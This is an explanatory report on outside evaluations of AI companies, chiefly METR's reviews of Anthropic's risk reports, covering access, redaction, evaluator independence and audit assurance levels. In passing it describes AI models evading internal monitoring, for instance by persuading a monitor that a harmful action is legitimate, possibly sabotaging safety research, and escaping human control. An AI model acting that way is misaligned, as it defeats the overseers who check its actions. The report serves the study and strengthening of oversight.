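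Charnock and colleagues propose terms for embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Evaluators should see what the company's own risk assessors see, and the company should give a specific reason for refusing any other request. Evaluators should publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company may remove sensitive information on narrow grounds, but the evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether a removal affects the conclusions. Serious concerns that the company leaves unresolved should go to its board or another oversight body, and later perhaps to government.

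Anthropic's terms for METR come close to this. The main difference is that Anthropic judges its own requests for removal. An outside arbitrator bound to secrecy could do that instead.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argued in its August report that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. It based this on the claims that its models probably lacked strong abilities to do harm covertly, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably stop harm from narrower kinds of misalignment.

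METR reviewed that argument before its team received top-tier access. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

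They agreed that the risk was low as of 15 July 2026, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of the company's safeguards or training. They also doubted that the report's methods would reliably detect a higher risk.

An evaluator can accept a conclusion and still reject most of the argument for it. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have a harmful aim, to be capable of carrying it out and to get past the safeguards. If there is only a 1% chance that the model is capable enough, the overall risk can't exceed 1%, even if the model certainly has the aim and the safeguards certainly fail. If its successor has a 60% chance of being capable enough, a low estimate of the overall risk depends almost entirely on the evidence about aims and safeguards, which METR found weak. METR's agreement about the July models should therefore not reassure anyone about the next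 ones.

METR criticized, among other things, how Anthropic had tested for covert abilities. The benchmark used to judge whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring missed some methods, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Later incidents involved such methods, and some of these incidents also fitted a type of misalignment that the report had described as unlikely.

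The public could not check an important part of METR's review. Anthropic's internal version contained examples of worrying behaviour by its models and showed how the monitoring had responded, though METR had to take Anthropic's word that the examples were typical. After reading them, the reviewers thought that two ways in which a model might sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They recommended publishing four of the removed items. Without those items, readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

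By November METR had access to more evidence than before, though its readers saw less of what it relied on. Anthropic shared extensive private data on how far AI was speeding up its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was free to give its overall conclusions and to list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

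METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, used the same access. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders have little evidence they could use to dispute either judgement. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

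Removals don't always matter so much. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no removed information had been important to its conclusions except where noted. Every evaluator could make such a statement without revealing the developer's secrets.

### Evaluators and their friends

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's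 non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee recently moved to METR.

METR answers that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials add that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to testing its models.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would generally have to withdraw from auditing someone she had lived with or dated. METR has only about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic.

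Gyges's points about money are weaker. METR accepts free use of developers' models, which he counts as payment. But an evaluator has to run a model to test it, so free use is a benefit only if METR gets more than its tests require. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. He suspects that the money was always meant for METR but says he can't prove it. A distant donor has less influence than a client who can refuse to renew a contract, though METR could still reduce the doubt by publishing the terms of its large grants.

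Critics worry about different biases. An evaluator who believes that AI could end civilisation may exaggerate the danger, while one whose friends work at Anthropic may play it down. The same evaluator might also do both, by being harsh on OpenAI and gentle with Anthropic. A company's admission that its drug damages the liver is more believable than its denial, because the admission goes against its interests. Similarly, if METR is inclined to favour Anthropic, its criticism of the company's monitoring deserves somewhat more weight than its agreement that the risk was low.

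Experts are scarce, and strict rules could make the shortage worse. Suppose 200 people can competently test a frontier model and 120 of them have worked for a developer in the past two years. A two-year waiting period would rule out 60% of the experts. But a shortage justifies using people with ties to developers only while it lasts, and it doesn't justify leaving their work unchecked. A developer could have two teams with different backgrounds examine the same question, or an evaluator could keep staff from assessing companies where they have friends. Governments could also train their own evaluators.

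### New evidence or a second reading

METR's October review was mostly an independent assessment of Anthropic's own evidence. Its reviewers found weaknesses in the company's argument but did not inspect the monitoring system themselves.

An assessment can still change what a company says. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, then issued an updated review that anticipated changes it expected the company to make to the public version.

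In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and, according to Charnock and colleagues, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Those findings were new evidence, even though the evaluator depended on Anthropic for access. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, they had six days and could not query the model involved. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

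Evaluators who run their own tests can find failures that a company leaves out of its report. Suppose a company's monitoring misses one harmful action in ten, and the company reports only the actions it caught. Someone reading the report may find nothing wrong with it, but an evaluator who stages 30 harmful actions has a 96% chance of seeing at least one go undetected.

An outside evaluator can do her work only while the company allows it. Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic could remove them if they made trouble. Henry Papadatos, head of the research group SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary measures are based "on their goodwill", which he does not think is enough. An evaluator who fears losing access might avoid awkward questions without writing anything false. A fixed-term contract would help, especially if the company had to announce and explain any early termination.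 A legal right of access would help more, because no developer could then offer the work to someone easier to please.

Brundage and colleagues describe four assurance levels for audits, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company's word. At AAL-1, the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2 they see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-3 they take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out that the company is deceiving them in any way that matters. Brundage and colleagues recommend that every frontier developer start at AAL-1 and that the leading ones soon aim for AAL-2. In January 2026, before METR's embedded work began, they considered AAL-1 the best existing practice and the two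 highest levels not yet feasible.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing. She thinks companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. In her view, outside investigators should instead produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgment of the evidence, and other scientists could tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one.

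NTIA, an American government agency that advises on telecommunications and technology policy, warned in its work on AI accountability that pressure to open internal evaluations to outsiders may make companies examine themselves less rigorously. The threat of a subpoena can discourage candid emails in the same way. An evaluator who runs her own tests depends less on how candid the company was in its records.
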